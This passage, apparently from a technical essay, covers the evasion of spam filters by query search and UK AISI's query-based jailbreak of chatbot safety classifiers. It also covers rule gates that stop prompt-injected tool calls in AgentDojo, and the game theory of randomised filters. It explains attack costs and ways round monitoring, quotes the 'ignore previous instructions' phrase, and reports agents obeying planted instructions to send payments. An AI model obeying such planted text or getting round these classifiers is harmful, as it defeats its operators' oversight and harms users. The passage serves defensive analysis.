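An attacker who can't get a copy can still do much of the search elsewhere. Lowd and Meek demonstrated this on two spam filters that they trained on 500,000 Hotmail messages, which volunteers had labelled as spam or legitimate. Both filters gave each word a weight, added up the weights of the words in a message, and blocked the message if the total was above a threshold T:

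w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ > T

Here wᵢ is the weight of word i, and xᵢ is 1 if the message contains that word and 0 if it doesn't. Words typical of spam have positive weights and words typical of ordinary mail have negative ones, so a spammer can lower the total by adding ordinary words. Lowd and Meek scaled the weights so that added words totalling −1 would get half of the blocked spam through. Ten words weighing −0.1 each would be enough, as would a hundred weighing −0.01 each.

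The attacker in this experiment couldn't see the filters' weights or query the filters. Instead, the researchers built word lists by comparing how often each word appeared in public text, such as news articles or online discussions, with how often it appeared in an archive of spam. This comparison is a rough substitute for the weights because one of the two filters, a naive Bayes filter, calculates its own in a very similar way. Adding 112 words from the best list got half of the blocked spam past the naive Bayes filter. Getting half past the other, a maximum entropy filter, took 149 words from the list that worked best against it.

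Those two lists came from different surrogates. With news articles, the attack took 112 words against naive Bayes but 735 against maximum entropy. With online discussions, it took 257 words against naive Bayes and 149 against maximum entropy. An attacker with no access to the filter wouldn't know which surrogate to choose. Fenaux and colleagues' image attacks likewise worked less well when the surrogate and the target were trained differently. A poor guess can even backfire, since adding random dictionary words made Lowd and Meek's messages look more like spam.

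### Searching with only "allow" or "block"

The attacker can settle such doubts by sending messages to the real filter and seeing which ones it blocks. Lowd and Meek (2005), in *Adversarial Learning*, give a precise account of this kind of search. The attacker starts with one blocked message and one allowed message, and may ask for the filter's verdict on any other. A cost function a(x) measures how much worse message x is than the one the attacker would ideally send, for example by counting the changed words. The cheapest possible miss then has a cost of

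MAC = min a(x), taken over every x that the filter allows,

where MAC stands for "minimal adversarial cost". The attacker succeeds by finding an allowed message that costs little more than this, using a number of queries that grows no faster than a fixed power of the number of words.

Attackers can find an input that a fixed filter lets through without working out how the whole filter behaves, which is harder. For a filter that adds up word weights, Lowd and Meek prove that it is NP-complete just to decide whether a given word can ever change the verdict. Computer scientists generally believe that such problems have no fast general solution. Yet if all word changes count equally, Lowd and Meek's method always finds an input that gets through, using at most twice the minimum number of changes and a manageable number of queries.

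In their tests, more than half of the searches that got started found an email that the filter let through at a cost within 17% of the minimum, and the worst result was 50% above it. The median number of queries ranged from about 9,000 to 261,000, depending on the filter and on how many words the attacker considered. Because the researchers let the attacker change only the words in the body of the email, 16.3% of searches against one filter and 27.6% against the other never got started.

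Some deterministic filters are hard to search this way. Lowd and Meek give the example of a filter that blocks everything except two particular inputs. An attacker who knows one of them can find the other only by a lucky guess or an impossibly long search, because each blocked guess rules out only itself. In a spam filter, by contrast, each answer helps with later attempts because a word pushes the total in the same direction whatever message it appears in.

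*Good Word Attacks* measures how much querying a filter helps a spammer. The table shows how many added words got half of the blocked spam through, and how many queries it took on average to find those words.

| Lowd and Meek's search | Words, naive Bayes | Queries, naive Bayes | Words, maximum entropy | Queries, maximum entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public text only | 112 | 0 | 149 | 0 |
| Short live search | 59 | 3,083 | 20 | 4,262 |
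| Long live search | 29 | 61,982 | 9 | 68,987 |

Against the maximum entropy filter, the first 4,000 or so queries reduced the number of words a spammer needed by 129, while the next 65,000 reduced it by only 11. The longer search makes sense only for a spammer who will use the list many times. The maximum entropy filter was the more accurate of the two on ordinary mail, with 31% fewer misses at the same rate of false alarms, but it was easier to beat with queries because it gave some words much larger weights. A filter's accuracy on everyday traffic is therefore a poor guide to how hard it is to beat with queries.

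Frequent retraining, which lowers n, was the only remedy Lowd and Meek found effective. Before retraining, the word lists cut the amount of spam the filters blocked by 63% to 99.9%. The researchers then retrained each filter on 5,000 more messages, in which the spam contained the added words, and both filters blocked about as much spam as before the attack. But the test used the same word lists as the retraining, so it doesn't show how well the filters would block spam containing words from a new search. Lowd and Meek write that they "assume (and hope!)" that defenders can retrain faster than spammers can find new lists.

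The filters on current chatbots take far more queries to beat, but attackers can still beat them using only allow-or-block answers. In February 2026 the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, reported an automated attack of this kind in *Boundary Point Jailbreaking*. The attack succeeded against Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers after about 660,000 queries, which cost about $330, and against OpenAI's input classifier for GPT-5 after about 800,000 queries, which cost about $210. Human testers had previously spent more than 3,700 hours on Anthropic's system and found only one fully successful attack.

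The results also worked on harmful questions not used in the search, so one search could serve many uses. Spread over 1,000 uses, $330 comes to 33 cents each. The full cost was much higher because the institute spent months developing the method. It has withheld some details, and a researcher at a leading company needed several weeks to reproduce the attack even with the institute's help. The institute also ran the searches on accounts that were exempt from bans.

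UK AISI reports that both companies have since developed measures against this attack. In a later test at Anthropic, however, Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026) found that the attack still evaded the latest deployed version of the classifier on 92–100% of test prompts (*Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities*). That test didn't cover account bans or other measures that might interrupt the search. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) bypassed 12 published defences, most with a success rate above 90%, though most of the original papers had reported attack success rates near zero.

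### The trail a live search leaves

A search of 660,000 queries is cheap but hard to hide. UK AISI notes that the repeated blocks would probably have led to a ban on standard accounts. If the filter blocked half of the queries and the operator closed each account after 100 blocks, the search would use up 3,300 accounts. A limit of 1,000 requests a day would stretch the search to 660 days on a single account. Either measure forces the attacker to obtain more accounts, which adds to S.

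An attacker with enough accounts could keep each one below the limits. UK AISI therefore recommends "batch-level" monitoring, which looks for suspicious patterns across many requests. A trial-and-error search tends to produce long runs of similar requests, which an operator could group together even if they came from different accounts. UK AISI gives no figures for how often this would catch a search or how many innocent users it would flag. A biology teacher whose questions keep setting off the filter might look suspicious, as might a company that sends thousands of customers' messages through one account.

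Attackers could also make fewer queries by accepting a worse result. When Lowd and Meek limited the search to 1,000 common words instead of 23,000, the median number of queries against the maximum entropy filter fell from 119,000 to about 10,000, but a typical message then needed 12 changed words instead of 10 to get through. They also expected that an attacker could save queries by first using public text to pick out promising words. Nobody tried to detect the search in these experiments, so they don't show how few queries an attacker would have to make to go unnoticed.

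Monitoring can also limit reuse. If each use of a miss has a probability d of leading to a repair, the attacker can expect about 1/d uses, so a search that costs S comes to S × d per use. A $330 search comes to $3.30 per use if the chance of repair is 1%, and $33 if it is 10%. Sharing a miss widely gives the defender more chances to notice it. The calculation assumes that a repair forces the attacker to start over, which is doubtful for a classifier if a slight variation of the old miss still works.

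Bans and rate limits can't stop an offline search, because the operator never sees it. A defender who relies on monitoring therefore has to keep the filter on its own servers and be careful about who gets a copy. An auditor who needs a copy for replay could sign a confidentiality agreement.

Monitoring also adds to the records needed to replay a decision. If an account closes after its hundredth blocked request, the verdict on the next request depends on the earlier ones, so the log has to include the running count. Monitoring across accounts is harder to audit because the verdict on one customer's message can depend on what other customers sent, as can also happen when a server processes requests in batches.

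## How well do fixed rules on an AI agent's actions hold up?

The attacks on spam filters and chatbot classifiers work by changing text until the filter lets it through. Fixed rules on an agent's actions can be harder to evade this way, because the attacker has to get the agent to propose a harmful tool call that also passes the rules, and the rules may not take the attacker's text as input at all.

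### Checking facts or matching words

A structural rule checks a fact about the action, such as whether the user named the payee, while a surface rule checks the wording or form of an input, such as whether it contains a forbidden string.

*NOMOS*, by Yu, Kim and Choi (2026) of the company Corners, describes a gate built from structural rules. A language model reads a written policy once and drafts the rules, which the gate then applies without using a model. Each rule lists the tools it covers, the condition to check, and the policy sentence it came from. A prohibition blocks a call while its condition holds. For example, an airline's gate might block changes to a basic economy booking. A precondition blocks a call until its condition holds, such as the customer having said yes. If the gate lacks the fact it needs, a precondition blocks the call, but a prohibition lets it through.

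The gate takes its facts only from the user's own messages and from data fields that tools return, such as the payee on a past transaction. It ignores the agent's statements, so if an attacker convinces the agent that the user has approved a transfer, the gate does not count that as approval.

One test comes from AgentDojo, a public benchmark in which attackers plant instructions in material an agent reads. A user asks a banking agent to pay the bill in a certain file. The file contains a message, supposedly from the user, telling the agent to send money to an unfamiliar account first. The agent obeys and proposes a $50 payment. One of the gate's rules allows payments only to recipients named by the user or already in the account's transaction history. The recipient is neither, so the gate blocks the payment and returns an error that names the rule. The agent can then continue with the rest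 of its task.

A rule against the string "ignore previous instructions" would have missed this attack, because the planted message doesn't contain those words. The operator could also block the words the message does contain, but the attacker could then rephrase the message. Rephrasing doesn't get past the payee rule, because the payment still has to go to the attacker's account. Another attack in the benchmark hides private data in the memo of a $0 transfer. The gate doesn't check the memo, but it blocks the transfer because the recipient is unknown.

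Three rules cover all nine of the benchmark's banking attacks. Seven of the attacks need a payment to an unknown recipient, one sets a password that the user didn't supply, and one redirects a scheduled payment. Yu and colleagues generalize this. Each attack has a set of checkable facts that must be true of the tool call that achieves the attacker's goal. The gate's verdict depends only on this set, so attacks with the same set get the same verdict. The number of rules needed therefore grows with the number of different sets, however many ways there are to word an attack.

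### Results on banking, airline and retail tasks

Yu and colleagues paired each of 16 banking tasks with each of the nine attacks and ran every pair twice, for 288 runs. Without the gate, 46.5% of the attacks succeeded, compared with none when the gate was in place. The agent still tried to make the attacker's call in 122 runs, and the gate blocked it every time, so the result doesn't depend on the agent being wary. In another 144 runs, the planted text also included claims that the user had approved the change and that the payee was already known. The agent tried to make the attacker's call in 61 of these, and the gate again blocked every attempt, so none of the attacks succeeded.

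The researchers wrote that second set of attacks themselves, and the company has not released the gate's code. Most of the 12 published defences that Nasr and colleagues broke had also looked strong in their developers' own tests, so an attempt by outsiders to break the gate would be better evidence.

The airline and retail tests used τ²-bench, a benchmark in which an agent serves simulated customers under a written company policy. On airline tasks, an agent running on a small open model broke the policy in 234 of 353 calls that altered records (66.3%). With the gate, it did so in 3 of 116 (2.6%). On retail tasks, the rate fell from 30.8% to 6.9%. The most common violation was changing a record without first getting the customer's confirmation. If one "yes" can cover several changes announced together, the drops are smaller, from 36.8% to 2.6% for the airline and from 13.6% to 5.3% for the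 retailer.

These percentages also depend on which policy clauses the researchers checked. They counted violations with a separate set of hand-written rules, since testing the gate against its own rules would have been circular. The retail set originally had nine rules, and under those the gate reduced violations to 3.3%. An audit then found two missing clauses, one about where refunds may go and one about exchanging an item for itself. Adding them to the set raised the measured rate to 6.9%, because the gate had no rule for either clause.

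The airline gate and the rules used to check it also share a mistake. Both forbid any change to a basic economy booking, but the policy lets passengers change cabin if they keep the same flights. Ten of the 234 violations recorded without the gate were cabin changes that broke no other rule in the set.

The gate raised the airline agent's chance of completing a task three times out of three from 23% to 37%. A forbidden cancellation leaves the airline's records wrong and makes the task fail, but if the gate refuses the call, the agent can try something else. Success on retail tasks didn't change significantly.

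Reddy and colleagues found a similar benefit on the airline tasks, where four hand-written gates raised GPT-4o mini's success rate from 29.6% to 42.0%. In one task, the customer lies to get a cancellation that the policy forbids. The agent handled it correctly in all 16 runs with the gates, and at most once in 16 without them, because the gate checks the booking record, not the customer's story. The gates gave no benefit on retail tasks where the tools already blocked forbidden changes.

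### Rules that match wording

The evidence for surface rules is weaker. In *Beyond Handcrafted Security*, Ruan, Li and colleagues (2026) had a language model study successful attacks on an agent and write rules to stop them. The rules match patterns in the agent's tool calls, such as a command to delete system files. In a test with attacks that unfold over several messages, the model wrote 97 rules in five rounds. Against the attacks the model had studied, the rules lowered the success rate only from 36.6% to 23.2%. On new attacks, the rate was 30.9% without the rules and 26.5% with them, a difference of about four attacks in a test set of roughly 80. Ruan and colleagues conclude that such rules can "memorize observed attacks" and add little protection against unfamiliar ones. In another version of the system, none of the 18 rules matched a command that an attacker had written so that the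 forbidden program's name never appeared in it.

Learned patterns did better against attackers who don't adapt. When attackers had planted false instructions in the agent's stored memory, the rules cut their success rate from 63.9% to 30.8% on new tasks.

The same researchers also had the model write general security guidance for the agent, based on the same kind of failures. The guidance reduced the success rate of new multi-message attacks to 4.8%, so the failures contained useful information that the command patterns didn't capture. But the agent has to use its judgement to apply guidance. In one example, the guidance included an exception for authorised security audits, and the agent ran a harmful search because the attacker had called it an audit. A pattern rule learned from the same failure blocked the search.

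Yang (2026), in *AgentTrust*, tested whether more work on this kind of rule would make it accurate enough. An existing set of 170 rules gave the right verdict on 95.4% of 630 test actions similar to those it was written for, but on only 48% of 189 more realistic ones. Yang then wrote extra rules for cloud services and software deployment, using development examples of the same threats, and accuracy on the 189 actions rose to 56%. The improvement came from actions with recognisable signs of danger, such as those involving cloud credentials, where accuracy rose from 40% to 70%. Accuracy didn't change for databases (29%), software packages (50%) or harmless monitoring actions that look suspicious (59%). The strong LLM judges in the study scored 83.6–85.2% overall.

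Yang argues that rules can't solve these remaining cases because a harmful action and a harmless one may look the same. An engineer fixing a fault and a thief might use the same command to read a stored password. This is a good argument against rules that check only the command, but a rule that also checked who had asked for the password, or where the agent was about to send it, might tell the two apart. An LLM judge would also need such information if the commands were identical.

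### The cost to legitimate work

Structural rules have the same problem when the fact they check doesn't differ between harmful and harmless actions. The table shows how the NOMOS gate affected attacks and ordinary work across AgentDojo's four types of task. Each type had its own three or four rules.

| Tasks | Attacks that succeeded, no gate | Attacks that succeeded, with gate | Ordinary tasks completed, no gate | Ordinary tasks completed, with gate |
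|---|---|---|---|---|
| Banking | 46.5% | 0.0% | 79.2% | 70.8% |
| Slack (workplace messaging) | 70.5% | 0.0% | 90.5% | 14.3% |
| Travel | 10.0% | 3.6% | 75.0% | 70.0% |
| Workspace (email, files, calendar) | 7.3% | 0.0% | 87.5% | 65.0% |

The gate made the Slack agent almost useless. A typical Slack request is to summarise an article that a colleague posted and send the summary to the team. The agent has to open a link found in a message rather than typed by the user, which is also what an attacker would want it to do. A rule that allows only targets the user named can't distinguish the legitimate request from the attack. Banking customers more often name the payee, or pay someone they have paid before.

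The 8-point drop for banking could be due to chance, since it was measured on 16 tasks run three times each. The gate refused only three calls in those runs, and the rest of the drop came from runs where it refused nothing. Two of the three refusals blocked a bill payment the user wanted, because the account number appeared only in the bill. The true drop may also be larger than 8 points, because the researchers revised the banking policy after seeing how it affected these same tasks.

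In *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026), Palumbo, Choudhary and colleagues tested two policies on the same deterministic engine, which separates the effect of the policy from the effect of determinism. Their system, FORGE, records which messages, files and tool results may have influenced each action. A rule can then block an outgoing email that depends on both an untrusted document and a secret file, but allow an email that depends on only one of them.

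On AgentDojo, 14.1% of attacks succeeded without FORGE, and the agent completed 83.7% of ordinary tasks. One FORGE policy blocked all consequential calls once the agent had read untrusted material. It reduced successful attacks to 0.6%, but also reduced completed tasks to 33.2%. The other policy checked whether the user had asked for the action and where the action's target came from. With that policy, 0.9% of attacks succeeded and the agent completed 62.5% of tasks. Changing which facts the rules checked therefore almost doubled the number of tasks the agent completed, with nearly the same protection.

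The source of the rules matters. In Progent, another system with deterministic checks, a language model writes new rules for each task from the user's request. When Yu and colleagues ran it on the banking tasks, 5.6% of attacks succeeded and the agent completed 62.5% of ordinary tasks. Of the 16 successful attacks, 12 occurred in two tasks where the user asked the agent to pay a bill but didn't give an account number. The request didn't identify the right account, so rules based on it couldn't exclude the attacker's. The NOMOS gate stopped these attacks because its payee rule came from the bank's policy and applied however the customer phrased the request.

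The developers of a competing system made this comparison, and they could reproduce only the version of Progent that writes its rules automatically. They cite better results from Progent's own developers, who reported that 1.0% of attacks across AgentDojo succeeded with automatically written rules and none with hand-written ones.

### Rules that don't work

A gate applies a faulty rule as consistently as a good one. When Yu and colleagues had a language model turn the two τ²-bench policies into rules, 29 of 79 candidate rules for the airline (37%) and 7 of 53 for the retailer (13%) had structural defects. One retail rule required the agent to verify the customer's identity before using any tool, including the two tools that verify identity, so the agent could never have used any of them. An airline rule required the customer's approval before the agent could look up a flight's status.

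Simple static checks, which examine a rule without running it, caught these defects. They compare each rule with the list of available tools and the inputs each tool accepts. For example, one check looks for rules that block the only tools able to satisfy them. In a separate trial without any checks, 8 of 14 airline rules and 3 of 5 retail rules couldn't work. A more powerful model made similar mistakes. One of its rules would have blocked all 14 airline tools until the agent had verified the customer, but the airline had no tool for verifying customers.

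Some broken rules block nothing, which makes them harder to notice. Several of the rules drafted for AgentDojo checked an input called "recipient", but the email tool's input was called "recipients", so they never applied to emails. Five of the workspace gate's six rule-and-tool combinations were inactive for reasons like this, and 7.7% of attacks succeeded, about the same as with no gate. On Slack, repairing one such rule reduced the attack success rate from 14.3% to zero. It also cut the share of ordinary tasks completed from 57.1% to 14.3%, because the repaired rule blocked legitimate calls too.

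A rule can pass every static check and still mean the opposite of the policy. A telecoms policy told agents to check that a bill was overdue before sending a payment request, but the model turned this into a rule against sending requests while a bill was overdue. Yu and colleagues found the error by replaying recorded calls from an agent that had worked without a gate. The rule would have refused 47 of the 49 payment requests (95.9%) in runs where the agent had completed its task. The same condition made sense for the tool that restores a customer's phone line, where it would have refused none of 44 calls. Because this test only looks for calls that are wrongly refused, it wouldn't reveal a rule that allows too much.

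People write faulty rules too. Reddy and colleagues compared each call that their hand-written gates blocked with the correct solution to the task. The cancellation gate was right all 161 times it blocked a call, but the baggage gate was right only 2 times out of 42 (5%).

A rule can also help with one kind of decision and harm another. In *Policy-as-Skill*, Mohsenzadegan, Tavakkoli and Kyamakya (2026) added fixed rules to a small language model that answered questions about made-up company policies. Accuracy at spotting conflicts between policies rose by 59.3 percentage points, but accuracy at classifying risks fell by 23.3 points. The gain is less impressive than it looks because every conflict question had the same correct answer, which was to send the case for human review.

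### Using a language model as the checker

An operator could avoid writing rules by having a language model check each call against the policy. Yu and colleagues built such a verifier, which read the whole conversation before every state-changing call. It made 347 model calls over 250 airline runs, and the average run took 37.1 seconds, compared with 21.3 seconds with the rule-based gate. The gate made no model calls and took about 3 microseconds per decision.

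The agent completed about the same share of tasks with the verifier (47.2%) as with the gate (47.6%). The verifier was much less reliable when it ran on a model that the company could host itself. The agent then had a 16% chance of completing a task five times out of five, half its chance with the gate.

Language models also make mistakes about facts that can be checked in a database. The researchers asked Claude Sonnet 4.5, a 2025 model, to review about 160 calls that their hand-written rules had checked. The results differed on 77. The records showed the model was wrong in 30 of these cases and the rules in three, while 43 depended on how to interpret the policy. In four cases the model classified a booking made 23 hours earlier as too old for a 24-hour cancellation window.

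The LLM judges in Yang's study did well on different questions, where the verdict depended on someone's intent and no single field recorded the answer. A gate could settle the 24-hour question with a rule and send only unclear cases to a model. The model would still be exposed to any persuasive text in the conversation it reads.

### Harm that the rules permit

No banking attack reached its goal, but in 8 of the 288 runs the agent made a payment that an attacker had asked for, to someone already in the user's transaction history. These payments totaled only $710. A second agent, running on Llama 3.3 70B, did the same in 11 of 140 runs and sent $41,250. Most of that was four payments of $10,000 each, made in a single task in which the user had only asked a question.

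The loophole is partly in the policy and partly in the way the gate tests it. Yu and colleagues say that the policy permits these payments, and the clause about payees does. But under another clause, the agent must not make a change that the user hasn't requested in their own messages. The gate checks this with a shortcut, counting any payment to a known payee as requested.

A similar shortcut let through an attack on the travel agent. The policy allowed the agent to create a calendar event only if the user had asked for that event, but the gate checked only whether the user had asked for some change. This user had asked for an email, so the attacker's event went into the calendar. In the retail test, the rule requiring confirmation did not cover the tool for changing a customer's address. That omission accounts for 13 of the 40 remaining violations.

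Other harmful actions complied with the policy as written. Palumbo and colleagues say of their own system, "If the policy permits an unsafe action, it will be permitted." The travel policy barred the agent from sending passport or card details to an address the user hadn't named. One attack got the Llama agent to send them to an address the user had named for a different purpose. The gate also has no control over what an agent says, and four of the five successful travel attacks on the original agent only involved getting it to recommend a particular place.

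The payee rule limits what an attacker gains from a diverted payment, since the money goes to people the user already deals with. This protection works only if attackers can't get into the transaction history. Yu and colleagues warn that someone who sent the user an unsolicited payment might count as a known payee. AgentDojo's attackers can't create transactions, so the tests didn't cover this.

The researchers suggest requiring each payment to match a specific request, but they haven't tested this. Their first banking policy required the user to confirm each change separately. They removed that requirement because AgentDojo's simulated users give one instruction and can't answer questions. A real bank could keep the confirmations, which would give customers a chance to stop a diverted payment but would also interrupt them for every ordinary one.

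## When does game theory favour a randomised filter?

Suppose an operator has two filters and can run only one of them on each message. Filter A misses harmful message a but blocks harmful message b, and filter B does the reverse. If the operator always runs the same filter and the attacker knows which, the attacker can send the message that filter misses and get through every time. If the operator flips a coin for each message, either attack has only a 50% chance of success. Meunier, Scetbon and colleagues (2021) illustrate the same effect in *Mixed Nash Equilibria in the Adversarial Examples Game* with a toy example of two classifiers. An attacker can always fool either one alone, but fails half the time against a random choice between them.

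### Who moves first

Game theorists call a fixed choice a pure strategy and a choice made with set probabilities a mixed strategy. If the operator runs A with probability q, message a gets through with probability q and message b with probability 1 − q. The attacker will send whichever message is more likely to get through, so the operator does best by making the two probabilities equal, which means setting q = 1/2.

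When both sides choose at the same time, game theorists look for a Nash equilibrium, a pair of strategies where neither side gains by changing only its own strategy. The two-filter game has no such pair of fixed choices. If the operator runs A, the attacker prefers a, which makes the operator prefer B, which makes the attacker prefer b, which makes the operator prefer A again. In the only equilibrium, both sides choose at random with equal odds.

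In a Stackelberg game, one side commits to a strategy and the other sees it before choosing. An operator who commits to a fixed choice raises the attacker's chance of success from 50% to 100%, but committing to a coin flip leaves it at 50%, because knowing the odds doesn't tell the attacker how the coin will land. An operator can therefore publish a randomised filter's design and exact probabilities, as long as each draw stays secret until the attacker has acted.

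The coin flip no longer helps if some third message gets past both filters, and filters trained for the same task often miss the same messages. The 50% figure also covers only a single attempt, so an attacker who can resend the message will probably get through soon.

### A measured example

Fenaux and colleagues tested nine attacks on 181 image classifiers, and their results show how much a defender might gain in practice by randomising. In their game, the defender deploys either an ordinary classifier or a hardened one. The attacker can't see or query that classifier, and prepares altered images on a surrogate that is also either ordinary or hardened. The table shows the average percentage of images that the defender's classifier got wrong under one of the attacks, VNI-FGSM. The images came from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs.

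| Attacker's surrogate | Ordinary target | Hardened target |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 58.16 | 30.01 |
| Hardened | 34.84 | 36.41 |

Suppose the defender uses an ordinary classifier with probability q. An attacker with an ordinary surrogate can expect an error rate of

58.16q + 30.01(1 − q) = 30.01 + 28.15q,

and an attacker with a hardened surrogate can expect

34.84q + 36.41(1 − q) = 36.41 − 1.57q.

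The attacker will pick the surrogate with the higher error rate. As q increases, the first expression rises and the second falls, so the defender does best by setting them equal, which gives 29.72q = 6.40, or q = 0.2153. The defender should use an ordinary classifier 21.53% of the time, and the error rate will be 36.07% whichever surrogate the attacker uses.

If the defender always uses one classifier and discloses which, the attacker can tailor the attack to it. The error rate is then 58.16% for an ordinary classifier and 36.41% for a hardened one. The defender therefore chooses the hardened one, whose error rate is 0.34 percentage points higher than that of the random mix. That is about 17 extra mistakes on the 5,000 test images.

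The 0.34-point loss that Fenaux and colleagues attribute to transparency comes from their assumption that a defender who discloses anything must make a fixed choice. A defender who announced the 21.53% mix would lose nothing, because the attacker would still get 36.07% with either surrogate.

Even this small gain depends on whether one counts total error or only the increase an attack causes. With no attack, the ordinary classifiers got 24.22% of the images wrong and the hardened ones 28.34%. An attack from an ordinary surrogate added 33.94 percentage points to the ordinary classifiers' error rate and 1.67 to the hardened ones'. An attack from a hardened surrogate added 10.62 and 8.07 points. If only the increase counts, the hardened classifiers do better against both surrogates, so the defender has no reason to mix. Mixing helps in this example only because the ordinary classifiers are more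 accurate without an attack.

The gains were also small for the other attacks. Fenaux and colleagues analysed each of the nine attacks on two sets of images, and a disclosed fixed choice left the defender worse off in 11 of the 18 cases, by at most 1.04 points. When the attacker could also choose among the nine attacks, the loss was 0.18 points on ImageNet and zero on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small images. The researchers suggest that mixing defences that differ more might help more, but they didn't test this.

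### Two theorems that seem to conflict

*Randomization matters* (Pinot, Ettedgui et al., 2020) proves that a randomised classifier can outperform any deterministic one. In its setting, a classifier sorts inputs into two classes, and an attacker who knows the classifier can shift each input a short distance. In one version, the attacker gains 1 for each mistake and loses λ for each altered input. No deterministic classifier is a stable choice here. The best attack pushes inputs near the boundary between the classes to the wrong side. The defender's best reply is to change how inputs near the boundary are classified, which creates an opening for a different attack.

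A defender can improve on a fixed classifier by finding the best attack on it, finding the classifier that best answers that attack, and using this backup a small part of the time. Suppose λ is 0.3 and the original classifier handles 80% of inputs. An attack that fools only the original was worth 1 − 0.3 = 0.7 to the attacker when the original handled every input. It is now worth 0.8 − 0.3 = 0.5, because it fails whenever the backup is in use. An attack that fools only the backup is worth 0.2 − 0.3 = −0.1, so the attacker has no reason to use it.

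Pinot and colleagues also built a mixture of two classifiers and tested it on CIFAR-10. Under a strong attack, it classified 55% of images correctly, compared with 42% for a single hardened classifier. It was slightly less accurate on unaltered images, at 80% compared with 83%. The experiment is weaker evidence than the theorem. *On the Robustness of Randomized Ensembles to Adversarial Perturbations* (Dbouk and Shanbhag, 2023) reports that later work found existing mixtures of this kind to be more vulnerable than their developers had claimed.

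Gnecco Heredia, Pydi and colleagues (2023) prove in *On the Role of Randomization in Adversarially Robust Classification* that for any randomised classifier with two possible verdicts, some deterministic classifier does at least as well against an attacker who knows everything except the random draws. The deterministic classifier blocks an input if the probability that the randomised one would block it is above a fixed threshold.

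The two-filter game shows why this works. Suppose filter A wrongly blocks 4% of harmless messages and filter B wrongly blocks a different 4%. An operator who can run both filters on every message can use two more rules.

| Rule | Attacks that succeed | Harmless messages blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Flip a coin between A and B | 50% | 4% |
| Block if either filter blocks | 0% | 8% |
| Block only if both filters block | 100% | 0% |

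The coin flip's results are halfway between those of the two deterministic rules. If the operator adds up the harm from misses and false alarms, the coin flip's total is the average of the two rules' totals, so at least one rule does no more harm than the coin flip. The general proof similarly shows that a randomised filter's error rate is never below the average error rate of the deterministic filters at all possible thresholds, so the deterministic filter with the best threshold does at least as well.

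### What reconciles them

One difference between the theorems is whether the attacker loses anything by trying. Gnecco Heredia and colleagues assume not, so their attacker will try an attack however unlikely it is to work. Suppose instead that each attempt brings a loss equal to 60% of the gain from a success. A 50% chance of success is then not worth taking, so the coin flip deters the attack, while blocking 4% of harmless messages. Blocking a message if either filter would block it also stops the attack, but blocks 8% of harmless messages, so the coin flip is now the better choice.

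The deterministic rule also needs more computing power, since the operator has to run both filters on every message. Replacing a random choice among ten classifiers would mean running all ten. Dbouk and Shanbhag note that a random choice is attractive when computing power is limited, because only one classifier runs on each input.

An operator might also have a strict limit on false alarms. If the filter may block no more than 5% of harmless messages, the operator can't use the rule that blocks a message when either filter does. The coin flip is then the only rule in the table that stays within the limit and still stops any attacks.

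Gnecco Heredia and colleagues also work out when a random mixture does better than the best filter in it. They define a "matching penny gap", named after a children's coin-matching game. For a given harmful message, the gap is the probability that the operator draws a filter the attacker could beat by some alteration of the message, minus the highest probability that any single alteration gets through. In the two-filter game, the attacker can beat either filter but no single message has more than a 50% chance, so the gap is 1 − 1/2 = 1/2. The rate at which attacks beat the mixture equals the average rate for its filters minus the average gap.

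Adding a weak filter to a random mixture can let more harmful messages through. Suppose attackers can get 20% of harmful messages past a good filter and 40% past a poor one. If they knew which filter would check each message, they would get an average of 30% past an even mixture. The mixture beats the good filter alone only if hiding the choice of filter lowers that average by more than 10 points.

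Some kinds of randomness produce no gap. For example, an operator might use one classifier but randomly vary the score at which it blocks messages. A message that passes at the strictest threshold also passes at every other, so the random choice of threshold doesn't affect an attacker who can find such a message. Gnecco Heredia and colleagues give a geometric version of this example, using classifiers with parallel boundaries.

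Tests of randomised image defences fit this analysis. *On the Security of Randomized Defenses Against Adversarial Samples* (Sharad, Truong and colleagues, 2020) tested three defences that randomly altered each image before classifying it. Randomness could help against attackers who knew only part of the system, but attackers who knew the whole defence beat all three. More randomness forced those attackers to do more work or make larger changes to the image. Random alterations are a poor defence if an attacker can make one image that fools the classifier after most of them.

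The theorem in favour of deterministic filters covers only two verdicts. Many filters have a third, sending an action to a person for review, and with three verdicts a randomised filter can be strictly better. Suppose a filter receives equal numbers of requests that it should allow, review and block. An attacker can rewrite requests of any two kinds to look the same, so there are three ambiguous texts, one for each pair. A deterministic filter must give each ambiguous text a single verdict. It can judge at most one kind of request correctly in both of its ambiguous forms, so the attacker can cause errors on at least two-thirds of requests. A filter that picks between the two plausible verdicts with equal probability makes errors on only half.

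### Fixing the random draws in advance

An operator can also make a randomised filter deterministic by drawing a set of random seeds once, then running the filter on every message with each seed and taking a majority vote. *Distributional Adversarial Loss* (Ahmadi, Bhandari and colleagues, 2024) proves that this preserves much of the original filter's protection if there are finitely many possible attacks and enough seeds. The guarantee holds even if the attacker knows the seeds.

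Suppose a randomised filter blocks every possible version of a harmful message at least 70% of the time. With enough random seeds, a majority vote across them will almost certainly block any particular version. The operator needs the vote to block every version, but the number of seeds required grows only with the logarithm of the number of versions. For a million versions, Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound, shows that about 230 seeds give 99% confidence. The more conservative formula in Ahmadi and colleagues' theorem gives about 46,000.

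The converted filter is better than the original on this message because it blocks every version every time. It is worse on a message that the original blocked only 30% of the time, since the majority vote will now almost certainly allow it. The method also doesn't help with an even coin flip between A and B, because the vote has no reliable majority.

Ahmadi and colleagues tried a version of this on CIFAR-10. They trained 11 classifiers, each with its own fixed set of random numbers in its early layers, and took a majority vote. Under three attacks, the vote was right on 63.0–67.0% of images. A single classifier that drew fresh numbers 30 times for each image and took a majority vote scored 62.5–65.9%. The small gain may come from training 11 separate classifiers, but fixing the draws didn't reduce accuracy in this test. Anyone with the 11 saved classifiers can also replay a verdict without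 a separate record of the random draws.

### Checks that can't cover everyone

Airport staff can't search every passenger thoroughly, which is the same shortage that makes the coin flip useful. In 1999 the US aviation authority introduced CAPS, a system that used a secret profile to choose passengers for extra screening. In *Carnival Booth*, Chakrabarti and Strauss (2002) argue that choosing at random would be safer. Passengers could tell when staff had singled them out, so a terrorist group could use harmless trips to learn which of its members the profile overlooked.

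Their example compares two airports, each able to give 8% of passengers extra screening. One chooses all 8% at random. The other uses the profile for 6% and chance for 2%. Chakrabarti and Strauss assume that extra screening catches 75% of attackers and ordinary screening catches 25%. The chance of catching an attacker whom the profile never flags is then
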